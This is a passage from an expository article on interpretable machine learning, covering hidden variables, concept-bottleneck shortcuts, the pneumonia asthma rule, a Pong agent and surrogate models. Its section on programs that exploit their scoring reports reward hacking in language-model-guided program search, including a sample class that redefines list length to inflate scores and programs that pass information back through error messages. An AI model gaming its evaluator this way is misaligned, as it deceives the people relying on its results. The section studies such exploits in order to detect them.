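Data from more patients at the same hospital would not correct the coefficient, since the doctors would still give more tablets to sicker patients. The formula would predict new patients' stays well as long as the doctors kept prescribing the same way. If a trial assigned the number of tablets at random, it would no longer rise with severity, and the coefficient would come out near −1. Recording severity would also solve the problem, because the number of tablets does not rise exactly in step with severity.

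The same thing can happen to an exponent. Imagine a survey of planets around other stars that happens to include close planets around light stars and distant planets around heavy ones:

| Distance (astronomical units) | Mass of the star (Sun = 1) | Period (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.177 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 5.657 |

All three planets obey Newton's theory, but in these data the star's mass, in solar masses, is exactly the square root of the planet's distance in astronomical units. Without the masses, the formula T² = a^2.5 therefore fits the periods (T, in years) and distances (a) perfectly. It has no strange constant to make a reader suspicious, and they may take the exponent for a discovery. For a planet four astronomical units from a star like the Sun, the formula predicts a period of 5.7 years, when the correct answer is 8. No analysis of the periods and distances alone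 could reveal that a quantity is missing. A physicist would be suspicious only because they already know Kepler's law.

### Hidden variables that change over time

In both examples, the omitted quantity stays the same for each patient or star, but in many systems it changes from moment to moment. *Data-driven Discovery of Digital Twins in Biomedical Research* (2025), a review of methods for learning models of biological systems, finds that most of these methods assume every relevant variable has been measured. This is a serious limitation in biology, where an experiment may track only a few of the thousands of substances in a cell.

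Measured variables can contain information about a hidden one. A photograph of a child's swing at its lowest point does not show which way the swing is moving, so its position alone doesn't determine where it will be next. But a second photograph taken just afterwards gives the direction and speed. Some methods in the review apply this principle by training a neural network to estimate the hidden variables from a sequence of measurements.

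Other methods include the hidden variables in the equations from the start. In a 2024 method by Omejc and colleagues, the user specifies the hidden variables, and the program adjusts their starting values and parameters until simulations match the measurements. A 2015 method by Daniels and Nemenman adds a hidden variable only if it improves predictions enough, so the program also determines how many there are.

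Neither approach ensures that a hidden variable will be one that a person would recognise. Suppose x is the position of the swing and h is its velocity. In suitable units, and for small swings, each quantity changes at the following rate:

- x changes at the rate h
- h changes at the rate −x

A learner that sees only x could instead use the hidden variable u = h + x. The equations then become:

- x changes at the rate u − x
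- u changes at the rate u − 2x

Both pairs of equations produce the same motion. The first pair is easier to understand because h has a familiar meaning, while u is a mixture of velocity and position with no ordinary name. A penalty on length would favour the first pair here, but only because velocity happens to give shorter equations.

Climate researchers face this problem on a larger scale. Climate models divide the atmosphere into blocks too large to represent individual storm clouds, so they need approximate rules for the clouds' effects. *Learning Prognostic Variables for AI Convective Parameterizations via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) looks for hidden variables that would carry information about the clouds from one time step to the next. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data into a few numbers, supplies the variables. Two programs, PySINDy and QLattice, then search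 for equations that describe how these numbers change. PySINDy turns the search into a linear regression.

Because such searches are sensitive to noise and need a lot of tuning, the researchers first train an ordinary neural network to predict the changes from the same inputs. If even a flexible network can't predict them, there is little point in looking for a formula. This is a sensible way to save time, and it scores each hidden variable separately. But a good score means that a variable is predictable, not that it has a physical meaning, since u in the swing example would pass the test as easily as velocity. A climate scientist would still have to name the variables by comparing each one with known properties of the clouds.

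### Missing axioms

When a program finds a formula, scientists will want to know whether it follows from accepted theory. Some systems check this automatically, but they can prove the formula only if their starting theory contains enough information. *Bridging the Gap Between Scientific Laws Derived by AI Systems* (2025) presents AI-Noether, which searches for the missing axioms needed to complete such a proof. It assumes that the formula, the known axioms and the missing ones can all be written as polynomials set equal to zero.

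Kepler's law shows what this involves. Suppose the theory already includes the acceleration g of a body in a circular orbit, but no law of gravity. The known axiom and the formula that needs explaining are:

- known axiom: p = gT² − 4π²a = 0
- formula: q = GMT² − 4π²a³ = 0

The formula does not follow from the axiom, which doesn't mention mass. Subtracting a² times p from q leaves

q − a²p = −T²(ga² − GM)

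If p and q are both zero, the right-hand side must also be zero. An orbital period is never zero, so ga² − GM must be zero. Rearranged, this is the missing axiom, g = GM/a², Newton's inverse-square law of gravity. Together with p = 0, it gives a complete proof of Kepler's law.

Algebra alone does not single out this axiom. *Bridging the Gap Between Scientific Laws Derived by AI Systems* points out that many alternative theories can imply the same equation. Kepler's law would also follow if the program simply added q = 0 as an axiom, which explains nothing, or if it added

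ga² − GM + gT² − 4π²a = 0

The longer axiom is the inverse-square law with the known axiom added to it. It works just as well for proving Kepler's law, although it adds quantities with different units and no physicist would propose it. The inverse-square law also applies to a falling apple, which has an acceleration, but the longer axiom can't be used there because the apple has no orbital period.

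## Terms whose meaning a neural network has learned

A self-driving car can follow a rule such as "stop if there is a pedestrian" only if it can detect pedestrians in its camera images. Since nobody can write a practical definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, engineers train a neural network to recognise one. People can still read the rule, but what counts as a pedestrian depends on the network's weights.

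In a concept bottleneck model, a network scores each concept on a list, and a simple second stage, such as a weighted sum or a decision tree, predicts the answer from those scores alone. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, the second stage is a logical rule. A person usually writes the rule in advance, though some systems learn it. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, by Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, gives the example of a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. For one image, the network gives a probability of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. If the two are independent, the probability that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability that the car must stop is 0.92.

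A reader can inspect the rule and see both scores, but not what in the image produced them. Training often doesn't specify what should produce them either, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. Developers usually supply only the right answers, such as "stop" or "go", and training adjusts the network until the rule gives those answers.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

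Suppose a network reads images of the digits 0 to 4, one at a time, and a fixed rule adds the two values. The training data contain many images but only four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first sum forces the network to read a 0 as 0, and the second forces it to read a 1 as 1. The other two only require that if the network reads a 2 as v, it reads a 3 as 5 − v and a 4 as 6 − v. All values must lie between 0 and 4, so v can be 2, 3 or 4.

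| Reading of 2, 3 and 4 | 2 + 3 | 2 + 4 | 2 + 2 | 3 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 (intended) | 5 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| 3, 2, 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 4, 1, 2 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 3 |

All three readings fit the training data perfectly. The second and third are reasoning shortcuts, in which a model reaches correct answers through a correct rule, but its concepts don't match their names. Someone who checks the rule will find nothing wrong with it, because it is ordinary addition.

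Adding one new sum to the training data would probably help, but more images of the same four sums would not. Any of the 11 pairs of digits left out of training, except 1 + 1, would rule out both shortcuts.

In the driving example, even training images with every combination of lights and pedestrians would not ensure that the network learns the right meanings. The rule treats red lights and pedestrians alike, so a network can report a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian, and a pedestrian whenever it sees a red light, and the car will still stop at the right times. But the car's explanation for stopping would be wrong, because it would report a red light when someone was crossing the road. Marconato and colleagues also consider reusing the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would then drive on when pedestrians were in front of it.

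With some rules, a network is less able to misread objects and still answer correctly. Marconato and colleagues describe a 2023 result by Wang and colleagues for networks that read each object separately. The result requires the rule to give a different answer for each pair of identical objects. Addition meets this condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 have different sums. A rule that reports whether two binary digits differ does not, because it gives the same answer for two zeros as for two ones. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 will therefore always give the right answer under that rule. The four sums show that even a rule that meets the condition is not enough if the data leave out pairs such as 2 + 2.

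### Shortcuts when the rule is learned too

If a system has to learn its rule as well as its concepts, a mistake in the rule can hide a matching mistake in the concepts. Bortolotti, Morettin and colleagues (2025) study this in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, using a network that has to predict whether the sum of two digits is odd. If the training pairs are all both even, both odd, or odd followed by even, the system can score perfectly on them by replacing even digits with 0 and odd digits with 1, then subtracting the second number from the first. But for an even digit followed by an odd one, a combination missing from the training data, this gives −1, which isn't a valid answer.

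Suppose the digits are 0 to 3, every pair appears in training, and the rule is fixed. The network can read each even digit as either even digit and each odd digit as either odd digit without changing any answer, which gives 2⁴ = 16 readings. It can also read every even digit as an odd one and every odd digit as an even one, which gives another 16. Order does not affect the sum, so the network can also exchange the left and right images, which doubles the 32 readings to 64. Only one of these is the intended reading, so there are 63 shortcuts.

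A learned rule can be any table with 16 entries, one for each pair of values. If the network uses one value for both even digits and another for both odd digits, only four entries matter. The other 12 can contain anything, so 2¹² = 4,096 tables work equally well. There are 12 ways to choose the two values and two ways to order the images, which makes 98,304 shortcuts of this kind alone. With more digits, the table has more unused entries, and each one doubles the number of tables that work.

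The first row below is an exact count, and the other rows are estimates by Bortolotti and colleagues. Their text gives approximately the first row's figures for the digits 0 to 4, but those figures match a calculation with four digits, not five.

| Number of digits | Shortcuts if the rule is given | Shortcuts if the rule is learned | The same, ignoring unused entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63 | 110,592 | 120 |
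| 6 | 2,980 | 4.5 × 10¹¹ | 17,400 |
| 8 | 262,000 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 4.2 million |

The last column better indicates how many different mistakes the system can make, because unused entries never affect an answer. Its values still grow quickly. Unused entries do matter to a person reading the table, because nothing distinguishes them from the entries the system relies on.

Bortolotti and colleagues prove that a system which fits its data perfectly must have learned the intended concepts and rule if four conditions hold:

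- Each image determines its concepts.
- The concepts determine the answer.
- When two concept values lead to different answers, the rule stage is less confident about a mixture of them than about the more clear-cut of the two.
- The task has no shortcuts in which the network assigns each concept a definite value and the rule gives a definite answer.

Predicting the sum of two digits satisfies the last condition, but predicting whether the sum is odd does not. Even when all four conditions hold, the guarantee allows renaming. The network may use the value 7 for images of a 3, as long as the learned rule treats 7 as 3. Someone still has to work out which value stands for which digit, usually by comparing the network's output with labelled images.

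Bortolotti and colleagues matched learned and true concepts as closely as possible before scoring them. The table gives F1 scores for a concept bottleneck model without concept labels. These scores run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms.

| Task | Answers | Concepts | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Whether the sum is odd | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
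| Type of scene, from images of simple objects | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Driving decisions | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

The first two rows give the clearest evidence for the theory, because they use the same kind of images and differ only in the question. On the second task, two other systems used only about two values for all ten digits. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simple solutions. Another system had the correct rule from the start and scored 0.99 on its answers but only 0.43 on its concepts. The driving result is harder to interpret because the model gave many wrong answers, so its poor concepts may partly reflect an ordinary failure to learn.

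The researchers also withheld every pair in which an even digit comes before an odd one, and tested the model on those pairs afterwards.

| Extra labels in training | Answers on the kinds of pair in training | Answers on the withheld kind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Correct answers for pairs of true digits | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| The digit in each image | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

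Judged by the middle column alone, the two models that fail almost completely on new pairs look slightly better. The model in the last row succeeds on new pairs, but the labels for the rule apparently covered all 100 pairs of digit values, including the withheld ones, so it did not have to work out the missing part of the rule by itself.

### When the list of concepts is too short

Shortcuts can occur even if the vocabulary contains every concept the rule needs. A missing concept causes a different problem. For example, if a car should stop for pedestrians and cyclists but its vocabulary contains only "pedestrian", the network may learn to give cyclists a middling "pedestrian" score, and the learned rule may stop the car whenever that score is above 0.3.

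| Scene | "Pedestrian" score | Car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.9 | Yes |
| Cyclist | 0.4 | Yes |
| Empty road | 0.1 | No |

The car always makes the right decision. An engineer who tests the "pedestrian" concept in the usual way, by counting scores above 0.5 as "yes", will also find no mistakes, because the network correctly classifies cyclists as not pedestrians. But the score carries information about cyclists that its name does not suggest, which researchers call concept leakage.

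Leakage undermines a main advantage of concept bottlenecks, that a user can correct a concept and let the rule recompute the answer. A user who sees the cyclist and the score of 0.4 may reasonably set "pedestrian" to 0, and although this correction is accurate, it causes the car to drive on.

Passing only "yes" or "no" to the rule would stop the leak, but the rule could no longer distinguish a cyclist from an empty road. If 10 of every 100 scenes show a cyclist and 50 show an empty road, the best available rule misclassifies the 10 scenes with cyclists, and accuracy falls from 100% to 90%. Developers therefore have a reason to let extra information through.

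Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023) note in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* that representing each concept by a single truth value can greatly reduce accuracy. Some models deliberately add an embedding for each concept, which is a list of numbers such as 2.3, 0.3 and −3.5 for "yellow". This improves accuracy, but none of the numbers has a meaning that a reader could look up.

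Barbiero and colleagues try to keep the extra accuracy while giving the reader a rule. In their system, the Deep Concept Reasoner, networks use the embeddings to build a rule for each case, and the system applies this rule to the truth values alone. For a piece of fruit, one network selects the relevant concepts from "soft", "round" and "yellow", and another determines whether each should be true or false. The resulting rule might be that a banana is yellow and not round. Barbiero and colleagues report accuracy up to 25% higher than that of earlier interpretable concept models, and rules that match the known ones on benchmark tasks.

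However, a rule that changes from case to case can hide a missing concept, such as "cyclist". The system could write "stop if there is a pedestrian" for an empty road and "stop if there is no pedestrian" for a road with a cyclist. Both rules are short, use the word correctly and give the right decision, but the decision depends on which rule the system chose using the embeddings. A reader who saw only one case would not notice. The system can also join the rules from many cases with "or", which here would give "stop if there is a pedestrian or there is no pedestrian". That rule is always true, which should make a reader suspicious. On a task such as adding digits, the listed concepts determine the answer, so the system doesn't need to switch rules in this way. The good results there may not carry over to tasks with missing concepts.

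### Concepts invented from images

Other systems respond to an incomplete vocabulary by inventing a predicate. Sha, Shindo and colleagues, in *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Invention*, present one for three-dimensional scenes, called NeSy-π. A network first learns to detect objects from labelled examples. The system then groups objects that lie along a line, searches for rules that separate positive scenes from negative ones, and combines promising rules into new predicates. In one example, it has to recognise objects arranged as a check mark and invents this:

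```
inv_pred1(G1,G2) :- slope(G1,slope5), slope(G2,slope0).
```

G1 and G2 are two groups of objects. The predicate has a written definition, so a reader can try to name it, as with `inv` or `p39`, once they know which directions `slope5` and `slope0` stand for. In the printed example, any scene with such a pair of groups counts as a check mark. The rule does not require the two lines to meet, so a cross with the same slopes would satisfy it too. Sha and colleagues describe the invented concepts as interpretable, but the system scores candidate rules by how well they fit the positive and negative scenes, which doesn't test whether a person would recognise the concept.

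In *Neurosymbolic Theory Revision through Predicate Invention*, Bocklandt, Derkinderen and colleagues (2026) present NeTheR, a system that starts with an expert's imperfect rule and adds neural concepts that have neither a definition nor a meaning chosen in advance. It makes one change at a time, looking for the change with the best expected gain relative to its uncertainty, and stops after a set number of changes so that the revised rule stays close to the original.

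In their example, the task is to find photographs by Alice or Bob that show a bird or a fish, except that Alice's animals must not be able to fly. The expert knows that birds have hollow bones and fish have gills, and writes:

(Alice or Bob) and (hollow bones or gills)

This misses penguins, which lack hollow bones, and ignores the restriction on Alice. The revised rule is:

((Alice and not hollow bones) or Bob) and (hollow bones or gills or N)

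N is the new neural concept. Bocklandt and colleagues suggest that, with enough data, it might learn to recognise wings.

The rule gives little support for that name. N affects the answer only for photographs by Alice or Bob of animals with neither hollow bones nor gills. If penguins are the only such birds in the data, N could respond to wings, to beaks or to black-and-white animals standing on ice. It could also ignore sparrows, since they have hollow bones and N doesn't affect the answer for them. And if the data include bats, which have wings but are neither birds nor fish, training will push N away from meaning "wings".

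Bocklandt and colleagues report that NeTheR was the only method to improve significantly on the initial rule in every setting they tested. This is evidence that the added concepts are useful, but the improvement would be the same whatever the concepts were called. To check the name "has wings", people would have to label photographs by whether the animal has wings and compare their labels with N's output. Ideally the photographs would include bats, ostriches and zebras, which help tell the likely names apart.

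### Comparing the remedies

Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but it matters which concepts people label. In the four-sum example, labelling images of a 2 rules out both shortcuts if the network learns to recognise other 2s from them. Labelling images of 0 and 1 does not rule out either shortcut, because the sums already determine how the network reads those digits. In the worst case, people have to label every combination of concepts, since a flexible network might read a digit correctly in the labelled combinations and wrongly in the rest. Making the network read each digit separately prevents this.

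To reduce the labeling work, developers can label only a few examples of each concept, called prototypes, and make the network classify new images by their similarity to them. This requires the network to represent images of the same concept similarly. Developers can also use a large pretrained model to label the images, but Marconato and colleagues warn that such models get even basic concepts wrong, and Bortolotti and colleagues point out that wrong labels can create shortcuts.

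Training on a second task with the same concepts can replace some of these labels. If the network in the four-sum example must also predict the products 2 × 3 = 6 and 2 × 4 = 8, both shortcuts are ruled out. One gets the first product right (3 × 2 = 6) but gives 3 × 3 = 9 for the second. The other gives 4 × 1 = 4 for the first product and gets the second right (4 × 2 = 8), so only the intended reading gets both right.

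The second task has to be chosen carefully. Marconato and colleagues discuss a network trained on the pairs 4, 5 and 3, 2. If it predicts each sum and whether the first digit is larger, it can still read 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. Contrary to what they state, predicting sums and products also allows an unintended reading, since reading every 4 as 5 and every 5 as 4 changes neither. Predicting the sum, the product and whether the first digit is larger would leave only the intended reading.

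Another method, reconstruction, requires the network to redraw the image from its concepts. This would rule out both shortcuts in the four-sum example, because one reads 2 and 4 as the same value and the other reads 1 and 3 as the same value. It can't rule out a shortcut that only swaps values, such as reading every 4 as 5 and every 5 as 4.

Marconato and colleagues summarise how well several remedies have worked:

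| Remedy | Digit arithmetic | Patterns of shapes | Scenes of simple objects | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | Prevented all shortcuts | Prevented all | Prevented all | Failed |
| A few labelled prototypes | Prevented all | Prevented all | Prevented all | Failed |
| Several tasks | Prevented all | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Reconstruction | Prevented all | Untested | Untested | Untested |
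| Reading objects separately | Untested | Failed | Untested | Untested |

These results may be too optimistic for systems that learn their own rules. When Bortolotti and colleagues tested such a system on odd and even sums, concept labels helped, but adding reconstruction improved neither the concepts nor the rule. They also tested contrastive learning, which trains the network to give altered copies of an image the same concepts and different images different ones. It reduced the merging of digits but did not otherwise improve the concepts.

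For the driving example, Marconato and colleagues suggest adding a constraint to the rule, such as that red and green lights cannot both be on. The network can then no longer report a pedestrian as a red light when the training image also shows a green light. But this works only if something other than the constraint determines when the network reports a green light. Otherwise, the network can satisfy the constraint by never reporting a green light, and go on confusing pedestrians with red lights.

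Tests on altered inputs can reveal some shortcuts without any concept labels. New pairs of digits expose both shortcuts in the four-sum example because the answers change. New road scenes will not expose a network that swaps pedestrians and red lights, because the car always makes the right decision. The tester has to check the concept scores instead, for example by editing a pedestrian out of a photograph and seeing which score falls. Such edits can also detect leakage. If adding a cyclist to an empty road raises the "pedestrian" score from 0.1 to 0.4, the score is responding to something other than pedestrians.

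Researchers can also look for shortcuts by training several networks on the same data and comparing their concepts. In the four-sum example, one network might read a 2 as 2 and another as 4, which would show that the data allow more than one meaning. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a bias toward simple solutions can lead every network to the same shortcut. This may have happened with the two systems that reduced ten digits to about two values.

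## What reading the rules can reveal about a system

The terms in a medical record are usually easier to trust than a neural network's concepts, which may not match their names. A doctor who reads a rule about asthma knows what asthma is and what it does to the lungs. In the 1990s, this knowledge exposed a dangerous pattern in models that researchers were considering for a trial with patients.

### The asthma rule

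A large project in the mid-1990s compared ways of predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5. On a second dataset, the networks' advantage was only about 0.02.

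The project also tested a less accurate method that learned rules. In logic-programming notation, one of its rules was:

```
lower_risk(X) :- has_asthma(X).
```

The pattern was real because patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. People with asthma also tend to seek care sooner, according to slides from a talk by Caruana (2017). The learner had no term for the care that patients received, so the benefit of that care appeared as a benefit of asthma. This is another case of omitted-variable bias. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent home patients who needed intensive care.

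The researchers chose logistic regression over the neural networks for use on patients. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing a single weight. They knew ways to repair the networks too, such as training them again without the asthma patients, but they worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received extra care, a network might have learned to send them home.

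About two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset with a newer kind of readable model, called a GA2M. The dataset describes 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, using 46 features. The model has one graph for each feature and ten more for pairs of features, showing how much each value or pair of values adds to or subtracts from the risk. It adds up these contributions. The researchers trained it on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352.

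| Model | AUC on the test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (many small models added together) | 0.849 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 |
| GA2M | 0.858 |

The readable model was therefore the most accurate of the five, although the differences are small. It had also learned the asthma pattern. Its graphs showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk by Caruana, explains that nobody noticed this in the 1990s because the rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease. Caruana believes that the old neural networks had learned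 these patterns, which would mean the researchers were right to worry about what else the networks contained.

The graphs also showed that the name "heart rate" was misleading. In the data, 91% of patients had a heart rate of 0, and nobody had one between 40 and 120. The people who compiled the records had apparently entered 0 when a heart rate was normal or hadn't been measured. A rule about heart rates below 10 would have seemed to describe dying patients, when it mostly described patients with normal heart rates.

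### Why the test patients did not reveal the problem

The test patients came from the same records as the training patients, so those with asthma had received the same intensive care, and the asthma rule was correct for them.

A test of this kind can even give a corrected model a worse score. Suppose the test includes 100 patients with asthma, five of whom died. One model gives each of them a 5% risk of death. A doctor edits a second model to give each of them a 20% risk, which is a better estimate of their risk if they stay at home. A common score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting a death as 1 and survival as 0, so lower scores are better. The unedited model scores 0.0475 and the edited one 0.07. Anyone who chose by test score would therefore keep the dangerous model.

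Testing the model's accuracy could have exposed the problem only if the data had included enough asthma patients whom doctors had treated at home. Collecting such data would have meant withholding care from people who needed it, and Caruana and colleagues note that changing or randomising patients' care for this purpose is usually unethical. Doctors could find the error without new data by reading the rule, because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

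However, the rule they read was not part of the neural networks. The researchers reasoned that if the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the more accurate networks must have found it too. This is plausible, since both learned from the same kind of data. But as the chest-pain pattern shows, a network may have learned a pattern even if it is missing from a short list of rules learned from the same patients.

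### A Pong player that relied on its opponent's paddle

In the video game Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents that play such games using named concepts. The agents receive a list of objects and their positions, extracted almost perfectly from the game's memory. Fixed functions compute relations from this list, such as the distance between two objects. A small neural network learns to choose moves from these values, and the VIPER algorithm converts the network into a decision tree, which plays the game. On nine Atari games, these agents scored about as well as or better than ordinary deep agents, which learn from pixels.

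The researchers traced one decision through the Pong tree and found that it depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles, and largely not on the ball. This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a small delay, so the vertical positions of the ball and that paddle have a correlation above 0.99. The researchers had not known this, and they suggest that the paddle may even be the more reliable guide because the ball flickers on the screen.

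To check this reading, the researchers tested the agents on two altered versions of Pong. In one, the opponent keeps playing but is invisible. In the other, it stops moving after it returns the ball. With the opponent invisible, both the tree-based agents and the ordinary deep agents played no better than random. Hiding an object also makes the screen unlike any in a deep agent's training, which could explain some of its failure. The version with the stationary opponent is a cleaner test because every object stays visible.

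Importance maps, another common way of inspecting deep agents, had not revealed the problem. They highlight the parts of the screen that influence a network's choice, and here they marked the ball and both paddles. A viewer would take this for sensible play, since the maps show which objects the network uses but not how it uses them.

The researchers corrected the problem by removing the opponent from the agents' list of objects. The resulting agents played well both in the normal game and when the opponent was invisible. The correction was simple because the vocabulary had a separate entry for the opponent. By contrast, the conditions in the Ms. Pac-Man tree that Qian and colleagues showed to participants use only the labels F1 to F16, so a reader could not tell whether a condition depended on the wrong object.

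Some problems can be seen by watching an agent play, without reading its tree. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys earns more points, so agents learned to stay at the bottom and punch. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the distance to the joey, and their agents then completed the level. The deep agents had relatively high scores but never completed it.

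### Programs that exploit their scoring

The Kangaroo agents did what their score rewarded instead of what the designers wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is common in evolutionary program search. In this method, a language model proposes edits to a program, an evaluator runs and scores each version, and the search continues from the best ones. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems and found that the choice of evaluator strongly affected the results. The output is ordinary code, so people can read it to find out how it got its score.

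Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, describe a case that comes down to a few characters. A language model stores data about every token, or piece of text, in its prompt. The evolved programs had to choose which of this data to discard, to save memory, while keeping the model's answers accurate. In simplified form, the last line of such a program changed from the first of these to the second:

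```
return ranked[-k:]
return ranked
```

The first line returns the k highest-ranked tokens. The second returns all of them, so the program discards nothing and gets an artificially high score. The edit was in a part of the file that the search was not supposed to change, but the software did not enforce this limit and the language model's prompt did not mention it. The faulty program's lineage also displaced a legitimate program that had come within about half a point of the researchers' best result. The researchers have since made the evaluator reject programs that return the wrong number of tokens.

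In other cases, a familiar word acquires a new meaning. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a 2026 study of people who use AlphaEvolve, reports that the system once "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length". Suppose the score rewards long lists. A program could then contain this:

```
class List(list):
    def __len__(self):
        return 1000
```

Every later line that computes the length of such a list gets 1,000, even if the list is empty. Those lines look normal, so a reader has to find the definition to discover that "length" no longer means length, as with a misnamed learned predicate. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* also reports that a language model helped users find common loopholes before a search began, but new ones still often appeared during it.

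*Harmony Harness* (2026) evolves the code that controls how a language model works on a task. Some of the evolved code contained assumptions drawn from the tasks used in the search. One version assumed that every security flaw was an out-of-bounds read, in which a program reads memory it should not, and that it always occurred in the same text-decoding step. Anyone who reads this code can predict that it will fail on other flaws. Reading the code was not enough to reveal another problem. The winning version scored highly on secure programming, but when the researchers inspected records of its runs, they found that the programs it produced were insecure.

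Reading a system's programs can also show that they did not exploit leaked information, which scores alone cannot establish. In the runs reported in *AgenticEvolve* (2026), 131 evaluations failed, and 120 of the error messages revealed where the evaluator's files were stored. An audit of all 90 runs and 13 earlier attempts found no program that used this information. In two runs, programs had deliberately used failed evaluations to send information back to the language model. One of these programs simulated about 150 rules on data it had generated itself and put their rankings in error messages. Neither run obtained any hidden test data.

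A search can produce thousands of programs, too many for people to read. The system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) therefore has a separate language-model agent read each program that passes its evaluation. If the agent flags a program as exploiting the scoring, the search stops using it as a starting point for new programs. This could prevent one exploit from spreading through the search. But it works only if the agent detects the exploit, and the language-model judges in the circuit trial missed an error in an explanation they scored highly.

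People cannot always understand a program by reading its code. Georgiev and colleagues often used AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that search for a mathematical object, and they report that these programs are hard to interpret. They could still study the objects the programs found. In such cases, it is easier to check the result than to understand the method.

### The deployed model, a surrogate or one decision

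When the rules are the deployed model, as with the Pong tree, reading them shows what the system does with its inputs, and editing them changes its behaviour. Often, a developer instead keeps a neural network in use and fits a surrogate, a readable model that imitates it. The usual measure of a surrogate is its fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same answer as the original.

A surrogate's high fidelity can hide the most important cases. Suppose a network that has learned the asthma pattern decides which of 1,000 pneumonia patients to admit. A developer fits a surrogate with a single rule, which admits anyone with danger signs and sends everyone else home.

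| Patients | Number | Network | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No danger signs | 800 | Home | Home |
| Danger signs, no asthma | 150 | Admit | Admit |
| Danger signs and asthma | 50 | Home | Admit |

The surrogate agrees with the network on 950 patients, so its fidelity is 95%. A doctor who reads the surrogate's rule will approve of it, yet the network sends home a quarter of the patients with danger signs. All of the network's dangerous decisions are in the 5% of cases where the two models disagree. A preference for short rules makes the problem worse, because a surrogate that also included asthma would be longer.

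Fidelity does limit how often the network can make a mistake that the surrogate never makes. If fidelity is F, the network can make that mistake in at most 1 − F of the cases used to measure fidelity. Here the limit is 5%, or 50 patients, and the network reaches it. A developer can learn more by listing the cases where the two models disagree. In this example, every patient on the list would have asthma, which a doctor would quickly notice. If the records did not include asthma, the list would look like 50 unrelated errors.

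Fidelity is also an unreliable guide to how well a surrogate performs. Qian and colleagues fitted surrogates to an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. A decision tree chose the same action as the agent in 78.0% of situations but earned 45.6% of its score. A logistic regression agreed with the agent less often, in 73.0% of situations, but earned 198.4% of its score. The original agent was weak, so these percentages may exaggerate the differences. Still, a surrogate that earns nearly twice the original's score is clearly not doing the same thing. Some actions matter more than others, and a single different action can lead to situations that the original agent never encountered.

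Other explanations cover only one decision. Caruana and colleagues trained a second GA2M to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had 4,456 terms, far too many to read, so they chose three patients and looked at the six terms that most raised each patient's predicted risk. For a patient with a 93% predicted chance of returning, the four largest terms all counted earlier hospital stays. These terms are part of the model, so they accurately show what contributed to the prediction. But the three explanations together cover at most 18 of the 4,456 terms.

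Reading more explanations helps slowly. If a fault affects a share q of decisions, the chance of seeing it at least once in m randomly chosen explanations is

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

If a fault affects 1% of decisions, someone who reads 50 explanations has about a 39% chance of seeing it, and may still fail to recognise it. Choosing unusual patients would improve the chances, but only if the reader can guess which patients matter.

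### Proving that a property holds for every input

A developer can have a solver look for a case that breaks a stated requirement, instead of reading cases one by one. If no such case is possible, the requirement holds for every input. In the pneumonia example, the requirement might be that nobody with danger signs goes home. The solver would prove this for the surrogate immediately, but the proof would not protect the 50 patients, because the network makes the decisions.

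Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, apply such checks to a system in which one neural network recognises concepts in an image and another selects a rule from a learned rulebook. The system then applies that rule to the concepts to make its decision. A rule can require each concept to be present, require it to be absent or ignore it.

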